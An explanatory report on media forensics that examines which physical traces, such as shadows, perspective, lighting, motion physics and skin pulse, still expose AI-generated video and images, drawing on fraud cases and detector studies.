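# Which physical signals will stay hard for generative models to forge

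## What is a physical signal, and what must a forger do to fake one?

A physical signal is a measurable trace of a real scene, body, device, place or moment that somebody can use as evidence. Examples include the shadow a lamp post throws across a street, the faint grain a particular camera leaves in all its pictures, the slight change of colour in a cheek with each heartbeat, and the few billionths of a second a radio signal takes to cross a room. The verifier is the person or system that must decide whether a recording is genuine or whether a real person is present, such as a news editor, a judge, a bank's identity software, or an accountant on a video call with a colleague.

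People have long forged photographs and edited tapes, but doing it well used to take skill and time. Generative models, which are AI systems that learn from large collections of images, video and sound to produce new ones, have made both much less necessary. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or audio that passes for a recording of a real person or event. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* that generating such media costs less than authenticating it thoroughly. They add that once people know fakes are easy to make, anyone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI. A useful signal therefore has to be missing or wrong in fakes, and present in genuine recordings reliably enough that an honest person can point to it.

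Two fact checks show that verifiers can face fake footage of a real event. On 8 October 2026 an attack destroyed a Saudia airliner at King Khalid International Airport in Riyadh, and a video of a missile hitting the parked plane soon spread. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026), published the next day, reported that the footage was fake and that the real photographs showed only the aftermath. Full Fact's *AI video of plane at Riyadh airport exploding circulates online* (2026) likewise concluded that a clip of the strike was made with AI.

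The other case is a fraudulent video call. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received an email, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, inviting them to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. The employee joined, saw familiar faces, and authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (US$26 million). Fortune (2024) named the company as Arup, the London-based design firm. Police said the fraudsters had used public video and audio from YouTube to impersonate everyone in the meeting except the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

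Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, arranged transfers of €95 million in February 2026 after a message that seemed to come from the parent bank's chief executive and a phone call in a lawyer's cloned voice. Banks and authorities later recovered more than half. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three people in November 2026. Prosecutors allege that the group took $129 million from companies by imitating executives and lawyers.

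### From scene to verifier

A recording passes through seven stages, and each one adds traces and destroys others.

An image starts with light from the sun, a lamp or a burning aircraft, which reflects off surfaces on its way to the camera. The scene itself follows physical laws, so shadows fall away from the light and debris drops at the rate set by gravity. The lens then bends the light onto the sensor, adding slight distortion and blur. The sensor is a grid of millions of pixels that turn light into electrical charge. No two pixels respond exactly alike, so every sensor leaves a fixed pattern in its pictures, which engineers call photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU).

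Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, so the processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, then reduces noise, sharpens and compresses the image. Current phones often merge several exposures, so a genuine photograph may not record a single instant. The file stores the result with notes on the time, place and camera model, which anyone with editing software can rewrite. Messaging apps and video-call services shrink and re-encode what they carry, and many strip the notes too. The verifier sees only the result of all these steps. A news desk with a clip from a messaging app usually has a copy of a copy, and the employee on a video call sees a stream compressed heavily to keep up with the conversation.

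### Where a fake can enter

In a presentation attack, the forger shows a real sensor a photo, a screen, a mask or some other imitation of a person. Identity services have defended against this for years, with mixed results. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested age checks on adult websites in Europe. Pointing a phone's camera at a screen fooled five of the ten providers that estimate age from a selfie. The other two methods tested, which replaced the camera's data in software, were more effective.

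Re-recording looks similar but serves another purpose. The forger films or photographs fake content on a screen or in print to give the file real lens blur, real sensor grain and perhaps the camera's own signature. These are all authentic, even though the camera recorded only a screen or a print. There may be no live check to beat.

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the sensor's data before it reaches the verifier, for example with software that poses as a camera. Any face in front of the real camera no longer matters. The Hong Kong meeting was probably an injection attack. According to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to legislators in June 2024, police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the whole conference in advance from downloaded clips.

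Buyers of identity checks have been slow to distinguish a fake shown to the camera from one inserted behind it, which is called an injection attack. In Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*, Victor Mendez of Verifyo complains that most procurement forms ask whether a product has liveness detection and never whether it can spot a virtual camera. Liveness detection tests whether a living person is at the sensor now, so it protects little if the verifier is not receiving the sensor's output. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the usual remote identity check, in which a phone photographs an identity document, reads the document's chip if it has one, and takes a selfie to compare. The European standard for such checks now requires independent testing of injection-attack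 detection.

Some cameras sign their files, and a forger can exploit this too. Stealing a camera's secret key, or getting a genuine camera to sign material that it never captured through its lens, lets the forger produce a fake with a valid signature.

The easiest method is to attach a false caption to a real recording. In October 2026 a viral clip supposedly showed hundreds of ships stuck in the Strait of Hormuz. The shoreline did not match, and Full Fact's *Viral clip shows Bangladesh coast not ships stuck in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) traced the footage to Chittagong. A detector that looks for signs of AI would have nothing to find in that clip. Forgers also mix methods. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) examined a video of supposed US strikes that combined real clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fake ones.

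### What each kind of deepfake inherits

Deepfakes differ in how much real footage survives in them, and this decides which signals can expose them.

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head and, as *Why Fake?* (2026) defines it, keeps the original pose, expression, background and lighting. Everything outside the face can come from a real camera at a real place, so a verifier who checks the shadows on the wall or the grain in the corner of the frame will find nothing wrong. The forger still has to fit the new face into the picture, and *Deepfake Forensics Adapter* (2026) identifies the main technical problems as blending the face's edges and keeping its lighting consistent with the rest of the image.

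In a driven face, which researchers call face reenactment, the target keeps their own face and someone else supplies the movements. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) describes this as animating a picture of one person with the pose and expression of another. Any real traces in the result therefore date from when that picture was taken, which may be years before the supposed recording. Lip-syncing is a narrower version that rebuilds mainly the mouth to fit new speech. In a lip-synced speech by a minister, the minister, podium and audience may all be real, and only the words false. Gazis and colleagues note that driven faces can look plausible in any single frame but still have inconsistent geometry or timing from one frame to the next.

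A text-to-video model generates the aircraft, the smoke, the runway and the camera shake together, so the scene inherits nothing directly from a real lens, sensor or place. Gazis and colleagues describe this as a move from tampering with evidence to fabricating events. The forger has the most to get right in this case, because the model must produce every regularity that a real scene would supply. A fully generated scene also has no seams, so a test that looks for a blending edge around a face will not find one.

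Gazis and colleagues blame many failures of deployed detectors on treating deepfake detection as one uniform problem. That seems right, because a detector's good score on face swaps is weak evidence that it will work on a video of an exploding plane.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Some checks ignore how a file looks and ask who handled it. They rest on a few ideas from cryptography.

A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. The common formula SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If a news agency publishes the hash of its original video, anyone can check years later whether a copy matches it bit for bit. However, the hash also changes when an app shrinks the video for sending,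 just as it would if a forger altered it.

A digital signature ties a file's hash to the holder of a private key. The private key is a secret number, mathematically linked to a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the file. The check fails if someone has altered the file since it was signed or, provided the underlying mathematics holds up, if the signer did not hold the private key.

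The verifier also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate authority, an organisation the verifier already trusts, issues a certificate stating that a public key belongs to a certain person, newspaper or camera, and signs the certificate with its own key. Authorities also certify other authorities, so in practice the verifier's software follows a chain of certificates until it reaches an authority on its built-in list.

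When a key leaks, the authority can revoke its certificate by publishing a notice that nobody should rely on it any longer. Revocation works only if the verifier's software checks for the notice. Even then, genuine older files can be hard to tell from forgeries. If a thief took a camera's key in June, the owner's signatures from March and the thief's from July look the same unless an independent service recorded when each was made.

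### Unaltered and true

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a file since the holder of a certain key signed it. It doesn't show that the event in the picture happened at the place and time in the caption, though people often assume it does.

The Chittagong clip could have carried a valid signature and still misled people through its caption. *Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud* (2026), a US Department of Justice press release, describes an odder case involving three former managers at the American subsidiary of Telekom Malaysia. Prosecutors allege that the managers claimed expenses for a December work trip to Las Vegas that never took place. When head office asked for pictures, they hurried to Las Vegas and photographed scenes with Christmas trees. If the allegation is right, these were real photographs of the real city and needed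 no editing. A signature on the image alone would have helped the managers, but one that also covered a trustworthy date would have exposed them.

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a failed authenticity check as proof that the content is false. A picture editor who crops and brightens a photograph changes its hash without changing its meaning. The Riyadh video was fake, but the airliner really was destroyed, so a viewer who concluded from the fake that there was no attack would have made a worse mistake than one who believed the video.

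### Two error rates

A signature check gives a yes or a no, but liveness detection usually gives a score, and someone has to set the threshold for letting a person through. Two error rates describe how well the system works at that threshold. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of presentation attacks that the system wrongly accepts, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine people it wrongly rejects. If 20 of 1,000 test attacks with masks and screens get through, the APCER is 2%. If the system turns away 30 of 1,000 real customers, the BPCER is 3%.

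Neither number means much alone, since a system that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero. The proportion of impostors among users also matters. Suppose 100,000 genuine customers and 100 impostors use a service with an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 1%. The service stops 95 impostors and lets in five. It also turns away 1,000 genuine customers, so more than nine in ten of the people it rejects are genuine. A bank that loses money on each genuine customer it rejects has a strong reason to loosen the threshold.

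An average APCER can also hide a serious weakness. If nine kinds of mask never work and a tenth always does, testing each kind equally often gives an APCER of 10%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth mask succeeds every time. APCER also covers only presentation attacks, so an excellent figure doesn't show how well the same product would handle injection. In the age-check study, a determined tester got past the products of five providers out of ten. That count is not an APCER, but it is arguably closer to what an attacker wants to know.

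### Four places where the difficulty can lie

The hard part of faking a physical signal depends on how the signal is checked. It may be matching what a recording looks like, answering an unpredictable challenge in time, obtaining a key or device, or controlling places, times and independent records. The following sections cover these in order.

Checks on appearance use passive cues, which are traces already in the recording that the verifier only reads. The forger can take their time, discard bad attempts, and test the result against any publicly available detector. Better generative models help the forger directly, so these cues will probably be the first to become easier to forge as AI improves.

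A live check adds a deadline. In a challenge-response test, the verifier sends something unpredictable, and a late or wrong reply counts against the caller. The Hong Kong meeting would have failed almost any such test, because the video was pre-recorded and there was no interaction. The fraudster gave the instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext, and carried on by instant message. Hong Kong police now advise people to ask a caller to turn their head and to use the conversation itself to test who is speaking. That advice works better against a recording than against a live impostor. Prosecutors in the Telekom Malaysia case allege that a hired stand-in used an AI program to wear a departed employee's face during a video call with the personnel department. A person behind a face swap can turn their head and answer questions, so the challenge has to be hard for the software rather than for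 the person.

Mendez argues for basing identity checks on cryptographic signatures, so that "the verifier checks a signature, not a face on a screen". Skill at making images does not help a forger guess the private key needed to sign. The forger has to steal the key, break into the hardware that holds it, bribe someone who has access, or get a genuine device to sign the wrong thing. These are problems of security engineering and custody, and they can stay expensive to solve while video generation gets cheaper. The drawback is that a file signed with a stolen key passes until someone discovers the theft, whereas a slightly odd face may still make somebody suspicious.

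The forger's last difficulty is that a fake can be checked against evidence outside the file. The Riyadh clip could be compared with real photographs of the wreck, and the Hormuz clip with the actual shape of the coast. Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) showed that a supposed recording of an incident at a US air base in Suffolk on 13 November was older than the incident. The Arup employee learned the truth by checking with the company. To pass these checks, the forger would have had to change the landscape or evidence held by other people.

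Such checks work only if the records are independent, which requires the verifier, not the caller, to choose the second source. Competent fraudsters supply their own. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) summarises an indictment in which the false chief executive sends the employee to lawyers at a large firm for confirmation, and the same group then impersonates the lawyers. Fideuram's chairman also received a confirming call.

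## Do light, perspective and motion still give generated scenes away?

Scene geometry needs the least equipment to check of any passive cue. An analyst can use a straight edge, and the rules hold for every camera and every AI model. Micah Johnson and Hany Farid proposed looking for inconsistent lighting in doctored photographs in 2005, and Eric Kee, James O'Brien and Farid published a test for inconsistent shadows in 2013. Both tests predate image generators and were designed to detect altered photographs, but they apply just as well to fully generated scenes.

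### Three tests with a straight edge

*Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) describes three tests based on the same geometry. A camera projects a point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z to the image position (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the focal length of the lens. Dividing by Z makes distant things smaller in the image. The rails of a straight railway stay the same distance apart on the ground, so in the picture they converge at one vanishing point. Other lines parallel to the rails, such as the edge of a platform, converge at the same point even if they are at a different height. Similarly, if the edge of a kitchen counter is parallel to the gaps between the floor tiles, it must share their vanishing point.

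The shadow test uses the fact that light travels in straight lines. A lamp, the top of a post and the tip of the post's shadow lie on one line, and a camera keeps straight lines straight. So in the picture, a line drawn from the shadow's tip through the top of the post leads to the image of the lamp. If one light dominates the scene, the lines for all the objects must cross at one point, which may be well outside the frame. The test works for the sun or a desk lamp, and for shadows on stairs or flat ground. When the light is behind the camera, the crossing point falls in the lower half of the image plane and the analyst extends the lines the other way.

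The third test uses mirrors. A line from an object to its mirror image crosses the mirror at a right angle, so all such lines are parallel in space and must share a vanishing point in the picture.

Here is a shadow example with numbers. Take a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, and count positions from the bottom left corner. Three posts have their tops at (200, 400), (500, 400) and (700, 400). Their shadows fall towards the camera, with tips at (100, 100), (550, 100) and (850, 100). The lines through each tip and top are:

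- first post: y = 100 + 3(x − 100)
- second post: y = 100 − 6(x − 550)
- third post: y = 100 − 2(x − 850)

The first two lines cross where 3(x − 100) = −6(x − 550), which gives x = 400 and y = 1,000. Putting x = 400 into the third line also gives y = 1,000, so all three lines meet at the sun's position, 400 pixels above the top edge of the picture.

Suppose a generator had put the third shadow's tip at (800, 100). The shadow would still fall in roughly the right direction, and few viewers would notice. But the third line would now cross the first at (450, 1,150) and the second at (300, 1,600), so no single light could have cast all three shadows. The test needs a third line because any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere. Small marking errors by the analyst matter much less than the forger's error. Marking the true tip five pixels off would make the third line miss the sun by about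 nine pixels, whereas the forged shadow's line misses it by 95.

Unlike most passive cues, this test holds up well when an image is processed or re-recorded. Cropping and shrinking leave the crossings intact, and compression only blurs the points a little. Filming a flat screen keeps straight lines straight and preserves their crossings, so lines that missed each other in the fake still miss each other in the recording. Sensor noise, covered in the next section, is not robust in this way.

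### What the tests found in 2022 and 2023

Farid tried all three tests on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. He made 25 pictures of kitchens with tiled floors. The tiles converged correctly to within a few pixels, but in every picture the counter's vanishing point did not match the floor's. He then made 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, and the shadows did not fit a single light in any of them. Finally, he made 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection. In all but three, the reflection plainly did not belong to the scene, and the more convincing reflections he analysed still failed the geometric test.

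A month later, Farid's *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) looked at shading. The brightness of a matte surface depends on the angle at which light strikes it. A sphere's surface faces many directions, so its shading reveals where the light comes from. Farid described the light on each sphere with nine numbers, and compared 50 DALL·E 2 pictures of a concrete sphere in a garden with 50 photographs. The typical lighting matched well, with an R² of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. He then compared the spheres within each of ten generated pictures, which contained five spheres each. Spheres in the same picture should share the same light, but their agreement was weaker, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69.

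These samples were small and came from one generator. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) automated the tests and ran them at a much larger scale. They first trained an ordinary classifier on pixels, then set aside for testing the images it could not sort into real and generated. They also trained three more classifiers without pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines in the image, and the third only a map of the perspective at each point.

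The detectors were scored by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The geometric classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97 across indoor and outdoor scenes. On images where the pixel classifier was guessing, the best geometric classifier still reached 0.80 to 0.84. The three geometric classifiers also caught different mistakes. In one picture a person's shadow looked right but a shelf broke the perspective, and in another the perspective was correct but two chairs cast shadows from different lights. Classifiers trained on fakes from only one generator, Kandinsky 3, also caught images from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not from DeepFloyd.

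### Current image models

The newer studies measure lighting differently, so their results can't be compared directly with those from Farid's cubes. Together, they suggest that large errors have become uncommon but smaller ones persist.

The clearest improvement is in shadow direction. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) removed one object's shadow from each real photograph and had an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, draw it back in. The instructions didn't mention direction, so the model had to infer it from the rest of the scene. Three judges who didn't know the source of the images found that the shadow pointed the right way in 85.9% of scenes. The model also corrected 83.2% of shadows that pointed the wrong way. The test is coarse, because a shadow can correctly point left and still be 20 degrees off.

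For *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) photographed 1,000 indoor views with a lamp on and off, then gave six image editors one version of each view and asked for the other. They compared the change in brightness pixel by pixel and judged the best editors "remarkably consistent with real-world physics". Google's Nano Banana Pro ranked first, and Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model, came third. All six made more mistakes in parts of the room that received little light from the lamp.

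The lamp was visible in those edits, and results are worse when the light source is out of sight. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) masked a grey sphere in photographs of about 1,000 indoor scenes, had 16 image models from the past four years paint it back, and estimated the light direction from the painted sphere. The median error ranged from 11 degrees for the best model to 35 for the worst. Accuracy had not clearly improved over the four years, and the best model dated from November 2024. The best commercial models did slightly worse than the best open ones. Models also tended to paint the sphere as if it were lit from the front, and the typical error was about 42 degrees when the light came from above and behind.

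An eleven-degree error in lighting direction is large enough to matter to an analyst. If the whole error were in the compass direction, the tip of a two-metre shadow would be nearly 40 centimetres out of place. People would probably miss it, which gives developers little reason to fix it. Giroux and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which viewers of real scenes began to notice inconsistent lighting only at errors of 30 to 40 degrees.

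In a fully generated scene, the straight-edge tests can only compare objects with each other, because there is no real sun to compare them with. Giroux and colleagues also had each model paint two spheres into the same photograph, then compared the change in light direction between them with the real change. For 12 of the 16 models, the median discrepancy was five degrees or less. A generated street could therefore pass the straight-edge tests with light that is slightly wrong in the same way everywhere. An object added to a real photograph should be easier to catch, because its lighting can be compared with the real shadows beside it.

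Evidence on perspective is thinner. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that parallel lines in generated images often don't share a vanishing point, but the models it names as state of the art include Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt, which were already in use in 2023. Mirrors and glass remain difficult. *Fill My Mirror* (2026) found that generated reflections often look plausible but face the wrong way or show objects out of line. Yin, Tao and Campbell (2025) write in *Refracting Reality* that image models are notably bad at transparent objects, because the view through the glass has to agree with the scene behind it.

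Reflections in the eyes allow the same test on a smaller scale. The front of the eye acts as a small curved mirror, and a person's two eyes face nearly the same lamps and windows, so the highlights should match in shape and position. *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026) shows that Google's Gemini 3 Pro lists mismatched highlights among its signs of an AI-made face. A forger can ask a chatbot for the same list. The sign is also a rule of thumb, not a measured error rate, and checking it requires a sharp close-up, because a highlight may cover only a pixel or two in a compressed video call.

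### Falling, bouncing and splashing

Video shows events over time, so a generator must also get gravity, momentum and friction right. The benchmark researchers use most directly to test this is Physics-IQ, which contains 66 experiments with solids, liquids, heat, light and magnets. Each was performed twice and filmed from three angles, giving 396 videos. A video model receives the opening of a clip, or a single frame of it, and must generate the next five seconds. Software then compares the result with the real footage on four measures: where movement occurred, where and when it occurred, where and how much occurred, and how far the pixels differ.

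The second real take sets the ceiling, because even a real experiment never repeats exactly. If the movement in two real takes overlaps by 0.8 and the generated video overlaps the real one by 0.4, the model scores 0.5 on that measure. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) averages four such ratios for each clip, capping each one at 1.

Their audit also shows that the scores are fragile. Unclear prompts or stray movements affected 57.6% of the samples, and after they corrected these and changed the scoring, the ranking of six video models shifted considerably. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. According to *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026), the two takes from the central camera are also identical files in 14 of the 66 experiments, so even a genuine repeat of those experiments would fall short of full marks.

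With those caveats, recent scores remain low. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) fine-tuned several video models to improve their physics, and the models scored between 29 and 45 out of 100 on the corrected benchmark. One scored 61 for where things moved but 34 when timing also counted.

Physics-IQ rewards a model for predicting one particular outcome, so a score of 45 out of 100 doesn't mean that the model's videos are detectable more than half the time. If a real ball rolls off the left side of a table and the generated ball rolls off the right, the model loses points even when its video obeys every physical law. A forger doesn't need to predict the real outcome, because there is no real footage of an invented event to compare against.

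Other benchmarks measure plausibility, which is closer to what a forger needs. VideoPhy-2 tests physical common sense in videos of people and objects in action, and PhyGenBench uses prompts built around particular physical laws. Their weakness is how the videos are graded. *SPAR* (2026), for example, uses an AI model, GPT-6 Sol, to grade the PhyGenBench videos, so the score depends partly on what that model detects.

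### Detectors that use motion and sound

Some 2026 detectors use violations of physical laws as evidence that a particular clip is generated. *PIVOT* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in four steps. AI models describe the clip, other software estimates positions, speeds and the timing of sounds, and a language model chooses the physical laws that apply and then checks the estimates against them. The check runs three times, and the detector takes the majority result.

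In the main example, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged a clip of a bouncing ball to be real, citing a plausible path and shadow. But the measured height of the bounces rose from 0.64 to 0.75 metres between the fourth and the sixth, although a ball that nobody touches loses energy at each impact. The gaps between the sounds of successive bounces grew from 533 to 631 milliseconds, when they should have shrunk.

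The trend is better evidence here than the absolute figures, because bounces that grow are wrong at any scale. A ball that rebounds to height h spends 2√(2h/g) seconds in the air, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A bounce of 0.64 metres should therefore last about 0.72 seconds, longer than any of the gaps in the sound. Either the clip breaks this rule too, or the software's estimate of the scene's scale is wrong, as it easily can be with one camera.

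To test the method, Zheng and colleagues assembled 513 real clips of simple events such as dropped coins, dribbled basketballs and carts on ramps. They gave the clips' first frames to two recent generators, Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1 Fast, which produced 951 counterparts with sound. On the test clips, the detector was right 70.3% of the time for Seedance and 72.2% for Veo. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging the clips directly, was right 54.0% and 57.2% of the time.

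| Event | Real clips correctly passed | Seedance fakes caught | Veo fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin drop | 21 of 26 | 3 of 26 | 13 of 22 |
| Slingshot release | 42 of 45 | 10 of 45 | 28 of 45 |

The detector's most worrying results were on coin drops, where it flagged five real recordings but only three of Seedance's fakes. Seedance usually matched the first impact with its sound and made later sounds fade plausibly. The detector did best on objects sliding or rolling down a slope, at about 79% for Seedance and 80% for Veo, because a long steady movement gives it many frames to measure. It did worse than chance on deflating balloons.

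*MotionPhys* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tracks points on the image through 48 frames, without analyzing objects or sound. It measures how sharply each path bends, how fast its direction turns, and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A small classifier uses statistics from these measurements to label each video real or generated. On GenBuster++, a public collection of real and generated videos, it was right 78.5% of the time, correctly labeling 84.2% of real videos and 72.8% of fakes.

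He and colleagues also trained the detector on videos from one generator, Open-Sora, and tested it on videos from many others. Its average AUC was 84.8, on a scale where 50 is guessing. That was only slightly better than X3D, a general video classifier with no physics built in, which averaged 84.1. The detector scored about 99 on Stable Video Diffusion, SEINE, AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter, all from 2023, but 60.2 on text-to-video clips from Wan 2.1, released in 2025. Some newer generators were still fairly easy to catch, so age doesn't fully explain the scores, but the motion errors that this detector relies on seem to be shrinking.

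Compression by messaging apps is another worry. He and colleagues removed or replaced up to half of the tracked points with little effect, but compression can disturb every point at once. Zheng and colleagues left each clip in its original format and say they don't assume their method is immune to changes in compression or resolution. The 70% figure on clean files is therefore probably at the upper end of what a news desk could expect.

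### Will the errors last?

The argument that light, perspective and motion will stay hard to forge is that generators learn to imitate how pictures look and contain no explicit model of a room, a lamp or a camera. Sarkar and colleagues argue that correct shadows and perspective need very tight coordination between distant parts of an image, and speculate that a fix would require a new kind of generator rather than more data. Two other results fit this view. *Shedding Light* found little change over four years, and Physics-IQ originally found that a video's visual realism is a poor guide to how well it follows physics.

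Farid wrote in 2022 that full perspective consistency might be just a matter of time, because larger models were producing steadily more realistic images. The 2026 results on lamps and shadows partly support him. Morita and colleagues think that training a model to reproduce realistic images forces it to learn where shadows fall, because a misplaced shadow is an error in the picture.

The stronger reason for doubt is that generators don't have to learn optics on their own. Conventional 3D graphics software calculates projection and shadows from an explicit scene, so it satisfies the straight-edge tests automatically. Researchers are adding the same constraints to generators. *MirrorVerse* (2025) improved reflections by training on a set of mirror scenes. *Fill My Mirror* imposes mirror geometry, Yin and colleagues build the law of refraction into each step of generation, and *ControlVP* lets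 a user correct the vanishing points of buildings. Video researchers are using physical realism as a training reward, as *SPAR* does. These tools serve artists and designers, but their output would also be harder to detect.

The cruder geometric tests perhaps have a few useful years left against careless forgers, but they have little value against someone who starts from a 3D scene. Generators are overcoming these tests at different times. Dedicated fixes for reflections appeared by April 2025 and for vanishing points by December 2025, while generators still got light from unseen sources wrong in September 2026. Defenders can only improve their measurements, because the laws of optics are fixed. Detection based on motion and sound has held up for even less time. Zheng and colleagues' detector already failed on Seedance's coins in the paper that introduced it.

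A clear failure on these tests is good evidence that something is wrong with a picture. But a competently made fake can also pass, so the tests do little to prove that a recording is genuine.

### What an analyst can explain in court

The straight-edge tests are the easiest to defend in court because an expert can draw the lines on a large print and the opposing expert can redraw them. Any disagreement centres on a few marked points and on whether the scene meets the conditions of the test. A genuine image can fail any of these tests for innocent reasons, which the expert's report has to rule out.

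| Test | What the analyst marks | Innocent reasons for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point | At least three edges that are parallel in the real scene | Edges that only look parallel, lens distortion, stitched panoramas |
| Shadow | At least three pairs of object point and shadow point | More than one strong light, soft shadow edges, mismatched points |
| Mirror | At least three pairs of object point and reflected point | A curved or warped mirror, two mirrors |
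| Bouncing object | Heights and impact times over several bounces | A push, an uneven floor, missing frames, edited sound |

Farid's lighting test is harder to present because the analyst needs the 3D shape of the lit surface. That shape is simple to get for a sphere, but for a face the analyst must also defend a reconstruction.

Trained classifiers provide weaker evidence in court. Sarkar and colleagues can produce heat maps that highlight a suspicious shadow, and He and colleagues can trace a verdict back to bending, turning or jerk. But that verdict comes from a classifier that combines 504 numbers, which a jury can't check. The bouncing-ball detector returns a named physical law, a time window and the measurements, and anyone can follow a finding like "the ball bounced higher each time." An expert would do better to repeat those measurements by hand than to submit the software's verdict,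 because a language model produced it and may answer differently on another run.

Asking a chatbot to check the shadows is no substitute for using a straight edge. Morita and colleagues showed AI models pairs of pictures that differed only in the direction of one object and its shadow, and asked which was physically correct. The 19 open models averaged 51%, GPT-5 reached 54% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 63%, while people scored 91%. The wrong shadows were typically turned by about 150 degrees. People can catch errors that large unaided, but they still need the straight edge for the smaller ones that current generators tend to make.

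## Do a pulse, sensor noise or mains hum still show that a recording is real?

The pulse in a person's cheek, the noise pattern of a particular sensor and the drift in a power grid's hum are too faint for people to see or hear directly, unlike a misplaced shadow, which becomes obvious once someone draws the lines. Software detects these traces only by averaging over many pixels or many seconds. Their faintness once seemed to make them good evidence that a recording was real, because developers train generators to satisfy viewers, and viewers wouldn't notice if the traces were missing.

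### From blinking to the pulse

The first test of this kind checked blinking. Early deepfake tools had learned from photographs of people with their eyes open, so the faces they made blinked abnormally. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that Li and colleagues built on this flaw in 2018. The test stops working once fakes blink normally, which developers could achieve by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data. Face swaps also copy the filmed person's expressions frame by frame, including blinks.

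The pulse looked much harder to copy because it comes from inside the body. Each heartbeat pushes more blood into the small vessels under the skin, and blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it. The face therefore changes colour very slightly with every beat, most clearly in green. According to *3D Blood Pulsation Maps* (Rohr, Dege and colleagues, 2025), the first evidence that a camera can measure this without contact dates from 2000. Engineers call the technique remote photoplethysmography, or rPPG.

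To extract a pulse, software first follows landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, and warps each frame onto a fixed reference face so that small movements drop out. It then averages the skin colour in each frame, which turns the video into three wavy lines for red, green and blue. Movement and changing light disturb these lines far more than the heart does. A standard recipe called CHROM deals with this by dividing each colour by its own average over the clip and computing:

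- X = 3R − 2G
- Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B
- pulse = X − αY

α is the spread of X divided by the spread of Y, and it is close to 1 when changes in lighting dominate. If a passing cloud dims all three colours by 1%, X and Y both fall by 0.01, so the changes cancel in X − αY. If a heartbeat lowers only the green value, by 0.1%, X rises by 0.002 and Y falls by 0.001. X − αY therefore rises by about 0.003, three times the drop in green.

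Seibold and colleagues use a similar method on ten-second stretches of video. They keep only the changes that repeat 0.7 to 3 times a second (42 to 180 beats a minute) and look for the strongest rhythm. They also measure two patches of background and subtract any rhythm they find there, because the background can flicker too. In one of their recordings it flickered about 150 times a minute, and in the fake made from that recording the flicker was about as strong as the pulse. Shortening the stretch from ten seconds to five tripled the typical error, from 1.4 beats a minute to 4.2.

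Developers first used the pulse to catch printed photos and replayed screens in face-recognition checks, and then to detect deepfakes. Ciftci, Demir and Yin published FakeCatcher, the best-known pulse-based deepfake detector, in 2020. It extracts pulse signals from three regions of the face, arranges them into an image-like map, and uses a neural network to classify the map as real or fake. FakeCatcher and similar detectors scored highly on the face-swap collections of the time. The reasoning was that a generator makes each frame look right but doesn't reproduce the rhythmic colour changes that a heartbeat causes in skin.

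Two results gave reason to doubt that a pulse shows a video is real. Fernandes and colleagues found in 2019 that deepfakes can contain a signal resembling a heart rate. FakeCatcher's developers reported that colour changes between 4.68 and 15 times a second separated real videos from fakes better than changes in the normal heart-rate range. Even the slowest of these would be about 280 beats a minute, so the detector was probably picking up something other than a heartbeat.

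### Whose heartbeat is it?

Seibold and colleagues tested the idea by filming twelve people talking and reading in a studio under uniform white light, and recording electrocardiograms from some of them during filming. They then made 858 fakes by swapping faces between the participants, and another 32 with DeepFaceLive, a free tool for swapping faces in real time. For each fake they knew the driving video, which is the genuine footage that supplied the head movements and expressions, and for many they also knew the true heart rate of the person in that footage.

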